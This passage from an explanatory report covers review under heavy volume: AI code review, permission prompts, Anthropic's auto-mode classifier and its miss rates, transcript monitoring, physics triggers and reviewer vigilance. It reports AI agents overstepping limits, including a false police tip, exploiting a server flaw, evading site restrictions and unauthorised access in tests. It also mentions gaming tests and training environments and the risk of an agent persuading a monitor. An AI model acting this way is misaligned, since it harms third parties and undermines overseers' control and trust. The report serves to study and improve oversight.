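This is triage, and it can catch more defects than rushing through every change. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month, 20 of which contain a serious defect, and 12 of those 20 are among the 200 changes to sensitive code. Reviewers who rush through all 1,000 and catch 40% of the defects find 8. If they carefully read only the 200 sensitive changes and catch 80% of the defects there, they find about 10. An AI reviewer that catches half of the 8 defects in the remaining changes brings the total to about 14.

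The advantage depends on knowing which code is sensitive. Teams often judge this by a file's location in the project, but a small change to an obscure file can bring down a whole service. The company also needs to know what the AI missed. In the example, 4 defects remain among the 800 changes that nobody read, and a monthly discard sample of 20 would contain none of the defects about 90% of the time.

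### How an AI reviewer performs

*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a system in which several agents search for bugs in parallel when someone opens a pull request. The system then tries to verify each suspected bug, discards apparent false alarms, ranks the rest by severity and posts comments. A review takes about 20 minutes on average. The tool does not approve changes, so a person still decides whether to merge.

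Anthropic used its AI code review tool on nearly all of its own pull requests before selling it. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% before the tool to 54% with it. The tool found issues in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect.

If most of those findings were real, people had been approving a lot of code with problems in it. But the figure probably understates false alarms, because a busy engineer may ignore a wrong comment without marking it. None of these numbers measures recall, the share of real problems that the tool finds. A tool that found one obvious mistake in every pull request and missed three subtle ones would score very well on all of them.

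Software teams are unusually well placed to measure what an AI reviewer misses. A bug that surfaces after merging is like an interval cancer, which is diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. Because the project keeps its full history, developers can often trace the bug to the change that introduced it, then run the AI reviewer on that change to see whether it catches the bug. To learn about bugs that have not surfaced, they can insert known ones into a few changes and count how many the reviewer catches. The team should choose cases that the model has not seen. A reviewer built on the same model that wrote the code may overlook the mistakes that model tends to make.

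In Faros's data, merges of unreviewed pull requests increased even as AI reviewers spread to a quarter of pull requests. The company counted a pull request as unreviewed only if neither a person nor an agent had looked at it.

### Open-source projects limit what they accept

A company can tell its employees to submit less code, but an open-source project, whose code anyone may use and improve, traditionally accepts proposals from strangers and often has only a few volunteers to read them. AI lets strangers produce plausible proposals with almost no effort, which leaves the volunteers with more to review.

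AI-generated security reports made review less productive for the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The project had paid people for finding vulnerabilities since 2019. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that more than 15% of reports had once proved real, but that the rate fell below 5% in 2025 as AI-generated reports arrived. At those rates, the volunteers went from reading about seven reports for each real vulnerability to more than twenty. The project stopped paying at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit unchecked reports.

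tldraw, a drawing tool with public code, went further that month and began automatically closing pull requests from outsiders. Its founder, Steve Ruiz, argued that if writing code is now the easy part, maintainers have little reason to want outsiders to do it. An outsider's description of a problem may be more useful to them than code that fixes it.

Both measures protect reviewers without using a machine to judge quality, which shows that growing volume need not lead to machine filtering. But they deter some good contributions, and projects can't easily measure this loss because they never see those contributions. Newcomers also lose the chance to learn from reviews of their small fixes.

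### What people still do at Google

Google says that its developers review the code AI generates, which makes up most of the company's new code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that the AI-generated share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and later to 75%.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI was automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, and that the process as a whole had not accelerated significantly.

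The 88% measures how often agents still depended on people, not the share of changes that a person examined. Somebody can steer an agent with two sentences of instructions and barely read the output. A change from the other 12% may have had a careful reviewer even though the agent needed no help to write it. A company could also make its agents less dependent on people without changing its review rules.

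A month later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His claim is in tension with October's finding of no significant acceleration, but it is compatible with the 88%, because AI can contribute a lot to changes that people also work on.

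Figures from OpenAI suggest that agents' need for human help varies greatly with the task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of a trained model. An average such as 88% probably hides similar differences, and a company could sensibly stop using people for some kinds of work well before others.

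### Whether tests and proofs can replace reading

In *The Final Bottleneck* (2026), Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, writes that when code arrives faster than people can review it, a team must either limit the inflow or let unread code through. He is reluctant to accept unread code because a machine cannot take responsibility for the result. On this view, whoever answers for a program when it fails needs to understand it, so a team should produce no more code than it can understand.

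A small team at StrongDM, a company that sells software for controlling access to computer systems, took the opposite position. Its *Software Factories and the Agentic Moment* (2026) requires that people neither write nor review the code. Instead, people write scenarios describing what a user should be able to do, and agents revise the program until it satisfies those scenarios. The team stores the scenarios where the coding agents can't see them, because an agent that knows the test can write code that passes it and does nothing else. Lawyers who set aside some documents for a final test of a predictive coding system do so for a similar reason.

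There are good reasons to check code with tests instead of reading it. Reading is a poor way to find many defects, and reviewers get tired, while a test can run ten thousand times. People already trust compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, without reading their output. But a compiler follows precise rules, whereas an agent has to interpret a request that may be ambiguous. Tests also cover only the situations somebody thought of, and a reviewer sometimes notices one they missed.

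Formal verification avoids part of that weakness. An engineer states a property in a logical language, and a proof establishes that the code has the property for every input within the stated limits. A small program then checks the proof and rejects any invalid step, so the team doesn't have to trust the proof's author, whether that is a person or an AI agent.

Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic announced that Claude, in a project with a partner, Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). In some cases Claude found bugs and patched them before completing the proof.

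One of the results is a proof about a library for RISC-V chips. It shows that single-threaded test programs (those that do one thing at a time) built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This rules out a common and dangerous class of fault more thoroughly than any reviewer could. The proof does not cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once, and a program without memory errors can still return the wrong answer.

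Somebody also has to check that the property is the right one. Suppose an engineer asks for a function that sorts a list of names, and specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, and an AI could prove it correct. The engineer needs to add that the output must contain the same names as the input. The checker can't detect that this requirement is missing, though a reader might notice in seconds.

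Proofs can save people a great deal of reading when the property to be proved is as simple as the absence of memory errors, because reviewing the specification takes far less time than reviewing the code. But a complete specification for a payroll system would have to cover every tax rule, contract and exception, and could be as long and as hard to check as the program itself.

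## AI agents, from approving each action to automated monitoring

A reviewer can reject a bad pull request before it is merged, but a coding agent also runs commands, installs software, and sometimes changes databases or sends data to other computers. Many of these actions take effect immediately, so a review of the finished code comes too late to prevent them.

### A working session

An agent works in a loop. A language model reads the user's request and chooses an action, such as opening a file. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which chooses the next one. The loop ends when the model judges that the task is finished. A log, or transcript, records the steps.

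A person can restrict in advance what an agent may do, approve each action before it happens, watch the run and interrupt it, or read the log afterwards. Deleting a database may take less than a second, so someone who is only watching will probably be too late to stop it.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to move a shop's website to a new version of its payment software and fix whatever breaks. In 90 minutes, the agent reads 150 files, makes 40 edits and runs 80 commands, mostly to install packages and run tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before every file edit and every command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Under that rule, the developer would get 120 requests, an average of one every 45 seconds. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, checking them all would take an hour. With three such agents running at once, the developer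 would have three hours of checking to do in 90 minutes.

The agent stops and waits at each request, so leaving it alone doesn't help. If the developer checked every ten minutes and approved one request each time, the job would take about 20 hours.

Some people run far more sessions than this. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Martin Emde, who had started 2,425 Claude Code sessions since December. Even at 20 requests a session, that would be 48,500 decisions.

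Much of this volume comes from how the product works. Requesting approval for routine test runs in the same way as for deletions creates many requests that nobody needs to see. The volume also depends on how many agents the developer chooses to run.

### What developers do in practice

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews of about an hour each with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them used agents daily for work. The paper describes four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning the task with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result.

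They rarely watched the agents work. Most had divided their work into small tasks that an agent could finish quickly, so glancing at the log or reviewing the output seemed sufficient. Several put more effort into planning, partly to reduce how much they would have to review later.

Reviewing was still hard. The developers had not written the code, there was a lot of it, and whenever they asked for a correction the agent might change something else, so they had to read everything again. One participant did read and approve every line. Others relied on four shortcuts:

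- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and checked the plan instead of the work.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the output and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

The last shortcut is the most worrying, because users supervise the agent least where they are least able to notice its mistakes. One developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Comparing agents is a sensible way to catch random errors, but not mistakes that both models tend to make.

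Seventeen interviews can show that these habits exist, but not how common they are. Twelve of the participants worked for Microsoft, the researchers' own employer, and nearly all were experienced programmers. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect less experienced users to have more trouble. The interviews also predate agents that run unattended for hours, and a developer can't supervise a long run with the quick glances that worked for small tasks.

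*The Oversight Fallacy*, a study by Passi and Singh published by the research institute Data & Society, describes a team in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents. The team checks whether agents can do ordinary laboratory tasks, such as running an analysis or drawing a graph, in a way that scientists would accept. It runs them under fixed conditions and studies the results and logs afterward instead of watching continuously. Sometimes an agent appeared to have finished a task, but closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data.

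Passi and Singh argue that a person can intervene usefully only if they know what the system can and can't do, can see what it is doing, and have real control over it. A pause button is little help to someone who can't tell when to press it. They worry that users will become "moral crumple zones", people blamed for failures they couldn't have prevented. They propose sharing the work of oversight with the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them.

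### What approval rates can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Anthropic takes these rates as a sign that many people approve by reflex.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that. If 99% of the commands were harmless, a perfectly careful user would have a 99% approval rate. Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude presented, so they evidently read some of what they were asked to approve. But users might reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, whereas they seldom have a reason to reject a harmless command.

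By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The 97% figure therefore covers only the prompts that users had not already disabled.

Anthropic also ran an experiment that tested attention directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did nothing harmful.) Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier, the model that approves or blocks actions in auto mode. The published totals imply this breakdown:

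| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Adding human approval to the classifier would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943. The testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the payment example, more than half of the 120 requests would come after the 50th.

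Anthropic sells the product that did well in this test. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing to lose, and developers might be more careful with their own company's database. But even if developers caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss nearly half.

### How a classifier replaces most prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review.

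In auto mode, Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without a check. It also allows edits inside the project, because developers can inspect and undo those later. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to the classifier, a language model whose instructions contain more than twenty rules against things like mass deletion, sending internal data elsewhere and skipping safety checks. The classifier must also judge whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, does not clearly permit deleting branches that colleagues share.

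The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. A separate check looks for hostile instructions in the web pages and files the agent reads.

The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick decision and errs towards blocking. The second reconsiders only what the first has flagged, and reasons about it at greater length. Anthropic published these error rates:

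| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms in 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses in 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its authority | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses in 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

For the 80 commands in the payment example, the first stage alone would raise about seven false alarms. Both stages together would raise about one false alarm in every three such sessions. However, the second stage also overturns some correct alarms, so the classifier misses more dangerous actions.

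False alarms take up much less human time here than in intelligence work, where an analyst has to check each one. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually tries something safer. A person has to take over only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The classifier's threshold therefore need not depend on how many reviewers are available, as it can in other fields. Anthropic still accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions to the agent's work.

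The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or somebody had flagged it later, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If those are also harder for a classifier to recognise, the real miss rate is higher.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, reducing the classifier's miss rate from 12% to 7% in tests with artificial attacks designed by Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI safety. These rates can't be compared directly with the 17%, because the attacks were deliberately malicious, while the 52 cases came from agents trying to be helpful.

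Some evidence from ordinary use points in the same direction as the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

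In one of the classifier's successes at Anthropic, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and Claude Code asked the user what to do.

### The argument that oversight wears people out

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this kind of inattention is a predictable result of how companies design agents. Users have to do their own job and supervise the agent at the same time. Because the agent produces more than they can follow and most of its requests are routine, they start to approve them without thinking. They also get less practice at the underlying work, which leaves them less able to recognise a mistake. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its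 operator is to take over when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues add that this could affect later models. If a company trains on users' approvals as a sign of good work, tired users will reward plans that are easy to skim. The next model may then produce smoother summaries that get even less scrutiny.

The evidence for these steps varies in strength. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that people stop paying attention within a session. The evidence for a longer-term loss of skill comes largely from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, and the training loop is a hypothesis. Passi also co-wrote both studies of agent users described earlier, so the agreement among the three works is not independent confirmation.

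According to the paper, an agent asks people to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way, whereas a search engine gives them results to evaluate. This is its response to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Users have adapted to permission prompts, but often by switching them off.

Mitchell and colleagues think better explanations and logs would help but not solve the problem, because a tired person may not read an explanation and a wrong one can mislead them. They also recommend enforced breaks, regular practice without AI, and reviewers who do not benefit from approving. They suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did with its testers. They acknowledge that these tests are a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the results to judge staff.

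In June 2026, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, gave a similar diagnosis in an interview with The Register. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* quotes him as saying that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first and then an "okay job", but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compared them to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but become less disciplined after weeks of false ones.

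Brandwine offered no measurements, but Anthropic's experiment supported him two months later. His solution, which Amazon uses, is to give every agent its own identity and record whom it is acting for, rather than try to keep approvers alert as Mitchell and colleagues propose. The person who deployed an agent is responsible for any failure it causes, even if they did not approve the particular step. Brandwine calls this "accountability end to end".

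This gives people a reason to think about an agent's powers before starting it, which may be more useful than making them click through its requests. But knowing whom to hold responsible does not restore a deleted database. If the person had no realistic way to foresee the deletion, they are in the position that Passi and Singh warn about.

Amazon therefore limits what agents can do as well. It prohibits some destructive actions outright, sets a maximum level of access for each agent, and adjusts permissions to the task. Brandwine said that an agent upgrading a database may keep trying to delete and recreate it, and will look for another way if it lacks permission. Explaining that the deletion would disrupt a live service worked much better than simply refusing. The Next Web adds that none of these measures is foolproof.

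### Keeping approval for what cannot be undone

Even though routine prompts fail, approval is still worth keeping for actions that are hard to reverse. In the payment example, perhaps two of the 120 actions would be, such as changing the live customer database and emailing every customer. A developer who had to review only those two could spend ten minutes on each and still do less checking than before. Anthropic itself recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers are using. Mitchell and colleagues also want agents to stop for explicit verification before consequential steps.

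Making approval requests rare is probably not enough. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in their sessions, before they had seen many requests. But those commands appeared in the same kind of box as harmless ones. A request that looked different, explained what would be lost and offered an alternative might get more attention. For the most serious actions, a company could require approval from a second person who has no deadline.

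In practice, a rule or a classifier also determines whether each action counts as serious. If it misses a dangerous action, no one is asked to approve it.

In most of the published misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. This suggests leaving the classifier to judge danger and asking the user whenever a dangerous action is only ambiguously authorised. Some prompts would return, but users could answer them in seconds because they know what they meant.

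### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

An irreversible action can look ordinary. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site where the Philadelphia police collect tips. Claude filled in and submitted a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

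According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police knew nothing about this until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) describes their anger that Anthropic took 81 days to tell them.

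The police site's spam marking, rather than Anthropic's review, limited the harm. If the tip had seemed credible, detectives could have spent weeks on it before anyone told them it was false. But a genuine tip wrongly marked as spam might also have gone unread.

Anthropic disclosed the case two days after notifying the police, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The report lists four kinds of unintended action: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. In one instance, Claude submitted forms on a government site when it should have stopped before submitting.

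Anthropic said the impact was minimal and that most cases involved "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. The company notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

Anthropic also cut off live web access for internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, mentions a new blocker as well, and Fortune reports that the company is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

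Cutting off web access is the most dependable of these measures for evaluations because it does not require a person or a model to notice a bad action in time. However, a test on copied or invented websites may reveal less about how an agent behaves on real ones. Cutting off access also can't be the only measure for agents that employees use in their daily work, because many of them need the web.

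### Models that monitor other models

Anthropic had already acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that evaluations were a gap in its monitoring. It published the paper in August, after incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company said it had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally used automated review on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

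Anthropic now monitors its agents in two main ways. In its internal cybersecurity evaluations, a classifier checks actions as they happen for attempts to escape the test environment or unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Other models read transcripts after the work is finished, so they can consider a whole session but can't block actions in it. Anthropic first used this slower method on its internal coding agents and has extended it to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents.

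Under this system, people mostly see what a machine has selected, and they can still make the wrong decision. Anthropic also uses automated checks to find faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models learn. A flaw might let a model get a high score by cheating. In spring 2026 the company was creating these environments faster than it could check them, and each flagged one needed a person's decision.

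Anthropic responded in April by freezing changes to the environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs. It could reduce the inflow because it was producing the environments itself. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training longer.

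The search for further break-ins was much larger. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It then widened the search to about 481 million. An initial scan of these looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, to Claude for a closer look.

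At two minutes each, one person would need nearly 9,000 working years to read all 481 million, and about 170 to read the 9.2 million. Anthropic chose to generate the transcripts, but no plausible number of staff could have read them all.

The wider search found all four incidents that Anthropic knew about by then and no others as serious. This is a useful but small check on the search. Even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents, finding them all would be statistically compatible with a search that catches as few as about 40% of incidents. They were not a random sample, since all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. A search for break-ins could also miss something like the Philadelphia tip, where the model used a public form in the ordinary way.

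The fourth incident happened in January 2026. The first search missed it because that search left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August, while assembling records to share with METR, the outside evaluator.

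## What the cases share and where they differ

Intelligence agencies, the military, social media companies, lawyers, radiologists and programmers have all faced more material than they could comfortably review. They handed different judgments to machines, and they differ widely in what they know about the items the machines passed over:

| Case | What grew | What machines took over | Who sets the threshold | What happens to the discards | Reversals |
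|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepted messages | Telegrams, then internet traffic | Choosing what analysts can open | The agency | GCHQ deletes most at once; no published samples | The US ended two collection programmes but went on filtering other traffic |
| FBI wiretaps | Foreign-language audio, electronic files | Selecting files; people review the audio | The FBI for files; for audio, the backlog decides | The FBI archives unheard audio; since 2004 its rules require samples of what linguists reject | None |
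| Drone video | Camera views, then proposed targets | Marking objects, then proposing targets | Not public | No published samples | Staff in Somalia disconnected Maven, then took it back |
| Social media | Posts | Removing posts, and now much of the review queue | The company | Meta samples what users view | YouTube gave work back to people in 2020; Meta narrowed automatic removal in 2025 |
| Legal discovery | Documents | Ranking documents, so that most go unread | Lawyers, who answer to a judge | The company keeps them and lawyers can sample them | None |
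| Breast screening | Scans per radiologist | Choosing which scans get a second reading | In MASAI, the researchers | One radiologist still reads every scan; a registry reveals missed cancers | None |
| Code review | AI-written changes | Commenting on changes, sometimes as the only reviewer | Each team | The project's history keeps every change; no published samples | None, but some open-source projects cut their inflow |
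| AI agents | Commands and other actions | Approving actions, reading logs | The agent's developer | Logs remain; Anthropic tested known cases and staged attacks | None, but Anthropic cut web access in its evaluations |

The organisation that owns the filter usually decides how much it may miss. Outsiders have a formal say only in legal discovery and breast screening, the two fields where researchers have measured misses best.

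Reversals were rare, and each followed a visible problem. YouTube's users were winning half of their appeals, Maven's marks flickered over the video that analysts were trying to watch, and Meta faced accusations of censorship. The two American collection programmes ended because they produced little of value and carried legal or political risks. None of these organisations is known to have given the work back to people because it had measured what its filter missed. Some of the filters may have missed very little, but most of their owners have published nothing that would show it.

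### Three meanings of "too much to review"

An organisation that says volume forced it to use machines may mean that no possible staff could do the work, or that enough staff would cost more than the work is worth. Sometimes the organisation chose the volume itself, so it wasn't forced to use machines.

| Role of volume | Where it fits best |
|---|---|
| No possible staff could do the work | Particle collisions; the first screening of posts on the largest platforms; scanning bulk internet traffic |
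| Enough staff would cost too much | The FBI's recordings and files; legal documents; second readings of breast scans |
| The organisation chose the volume | Wide-area drone cameras and proposed targets; AI-written code inside companies; the actions of AI agents |

Particle physics has the clearest example of work that no staff could do. The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, a laboratory near Geneva, sends bunches of protons through each other inside several detectors. In one of these, CMS, bunches cross about 30 million times a second, according to *Performance of heavy-flavour jet identification in the CMS high-level trigger* (2026). Dozens of protons may collide in each crossing. CMS cannot store or process data from every crossing, so a two-stage filter, called a trigger, selects which to keep. Custom electronics use coarse information from part of the detector and pass on up to 110,000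 crossings a second. Software on a farm of commercial processors then keeps a few thousand a second, or roughly one in 10,000 of the original crossings.

If a person could judge a collision in a minute, CMS would need 1.8 billion people on duty at any moment. They would still be too slow, because the electronics have about four microseconds for each decision.

Physicists lose little by delegating the filtering to a machine, because they write the trigger's rules and the collider soon produces another collision much like the one the trigger discarded. An intelligence agency that discards a warning may never receive another.

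The laboratory chose to produce a large number of collisions because some of the particles it looks for are extremely rare. An organisation can therefore have good reason to choose a volume of data that nobody can review, but it should expect questions about what its filter drops, and physicists have prepared for them.

### Samples that bypass the trigger

ATLAS, another of the collider's detectors, has a similar two-stage trigger, as Toffolin describes in *The ATLAS Trigger System* (2026). ATLAS also records some crossings at random. *Calorimeter-Based Triggers at the ATLAS Detector for Searches for Supersymmetry* (2012) explains that such a sample is unbiased if the random trigger works correctly.

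A random sample will contain hardly any rare collisions, so ATLAS also makes a weighted one. *Operation of the ATLAS trigger system in Run 2* (2020) describes special runs that record a higher share of interesting-looking collisions, along with some random ones. During these runs, the second stage of the trigger doesn't reject any collisions based on what they contain. Physicists later give each collision a weight that corrects for this bias, and use the sample to calculate how many collisions each rule would accept.

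CMS has gone further and installed equipment that records coarse data on every crossing, without any filter. *Development of the CMS detector for the CERN LHC Run 3* (2023) lists closer monitoring of the trigger among the benefits.

Other fields could borrow the weighting method. The filter described at the start received a million items a day, 100 of which mattered. The lower threshold caught 99 of them and the higher one caught 80, so 19 of the 20 that the higher one missed scored between the two thresholds. About 9,000 items a day fell in that range. With the higher threshold, a reviewer who read 1,000 discards a day would find a miss about once in 50 days if they were chosen at random from everything the filter dropped, and about two a day if they were chosen at random from that range.

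The remaining miss scored below both thresholds, and only a sample of the low-scoring items could reveal it. ATLAS includes random crossings in its weighted sample for much the same reason. Reading just below the threshold also depends on the filter's ranking, because if the filter gives dangerous items very low scores, this method will make the filter look better than it is.

### Assigning the other cases

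Doing the first screening of posts on Meta's platforms, or of bulk internet traffic, by hand would take millions of people, more than any organisation could hire. This volume justifies using software for the first pass, but it doesn't explain why software also makes the final decision, because Meta could probably pay people to read the posts that its software flags for removal.

Anthropic's search of its agent transcripts is similar, because a large team could have read the ones the initial scan selected. Anthropic also generated the transcripts, so this case fits two rows of the table.

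Cost better explains the FBI's backlog. Each unheard hour of audio would have cost about $70 in linguists' pay and benefits to review. Whether that was worth paying depends on how many of those hours mattered, which the FBI never estimated. Cost is easier to defend as a reason in legal discovery, because judges must weigh it under the court rules and the other side can argue that too little was spent on the search. Sweden was still paying for two readings of every scan when MASAI began, so the workload had made delegation attractive there but had not yet forced it.

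The organisations in the bottom row of the table could have chosen to have less to review. The Air Force could have bought fewer wide-area cameras, commanders could ask for fewer proposed targets, and a company could run fewer coding agents. Competitors may make such restraint difficult, but that pressure comes from the market rather than from the number of items.

Social media companies are harder to place in the table. Users write the posts, but as Gillespie argued, the companies chose to grow so large. Meta's recent decision to give language models much of the review queue doesn't fit any row, because Meta mainly argues that the models do the work better.

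### A conference that limits its submissions

Conference organisers can't control how many papers researchers write, but they can limit how many they review. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted such limits for its 2027 edition. Its organisers say AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports about 800 submissions for each of the two previous editions and predicts 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules.

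No author may appear on more than five submissions. Authors must give their names, post the paper publicly, and submit a 20 to 30 minute video of at least one of them explaining the work. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they may reject a paper solely because its talk is poor. The video requirement therefore gives authors more work without necessarily giving reviewers more.

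Even so, STOC's public list had 1,665 papers in November 2026, about twice the usual number and slightly above the predicted range. That count dates from before the video deadline, so some papers may have dropped out since. If each paper gets three reviews, the 99 programme committee members would have about 50 reviews each, although they can pass some to outside reviewers.

The count doesn't prove that the rules failed, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without them. But a limit per author doesn't limit the number of authors. For 2027, ICLR, the machine-learning conference whose reviewers had kept pace until 2026, allowed each author 20 papers, or one paper if they had never published at a major conference in the field. According to STOC's organisers, ICLR still received 60,000 submissions, three times as many as the year before. At four reviews each, as in earlier years,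 they would need 240,000 reviews.

Along with its limits, STOC lets reviewers use language models to check proofs and earlier work, but people remain responsible for every review and decision. A field can therefore keep the final judgment with people when volume doubles, at least for one year, though nobody knows yet how good the reviews will be.

### Why people miss rare things

In most of the arrangements in the table, people review items that a machine has selected, and usually few of those are real finds. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues studied this kind of work by giving volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task. The miss rate quadrupled when the share of images containing a target was reduced from 50% to 1%, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts.

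People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner and to need stronger evidence before they call something a target. They also miss some targets because they are used to pressing the button for "nothing there" and press it by mistake.

Wolfe later tested newly trained airport screeners. They searched five sets of images, and threats were rare in all but the fourth. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the screeners found threats more reliably in the fourth set, and that the improvement lasted into the fifth, when threats were rare again.

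The best evidence from ordinary work comes from a hospital. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted scan. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the scans they read showed cancer. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory session, where the rate was 50%.

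The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, so frequency may not explain the whole gap. But Evans and colleagues point out that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real and waiting for results.

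The filter with the lower threshold passes on 99 of the 100 items that matter each day. About 1% of its flags are correct, which is close to the frequency of cancer in the clinic. If its 20 reviewers missed 30% of the real items they saw, the filter and the reviewers together would find only 69 of the 100.

A better filter gives these reviewers less to read and makes real finds more common in what they do read, but it makes the work harder for anyone who checks what it rejected. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that AI triage may shift radiologists' decisions without their noticing, because it changes how common cancer is among the scans they read. In MASAI, cancer was far rarer among the low-scoring scans than in the hospital study.

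### Planted test items

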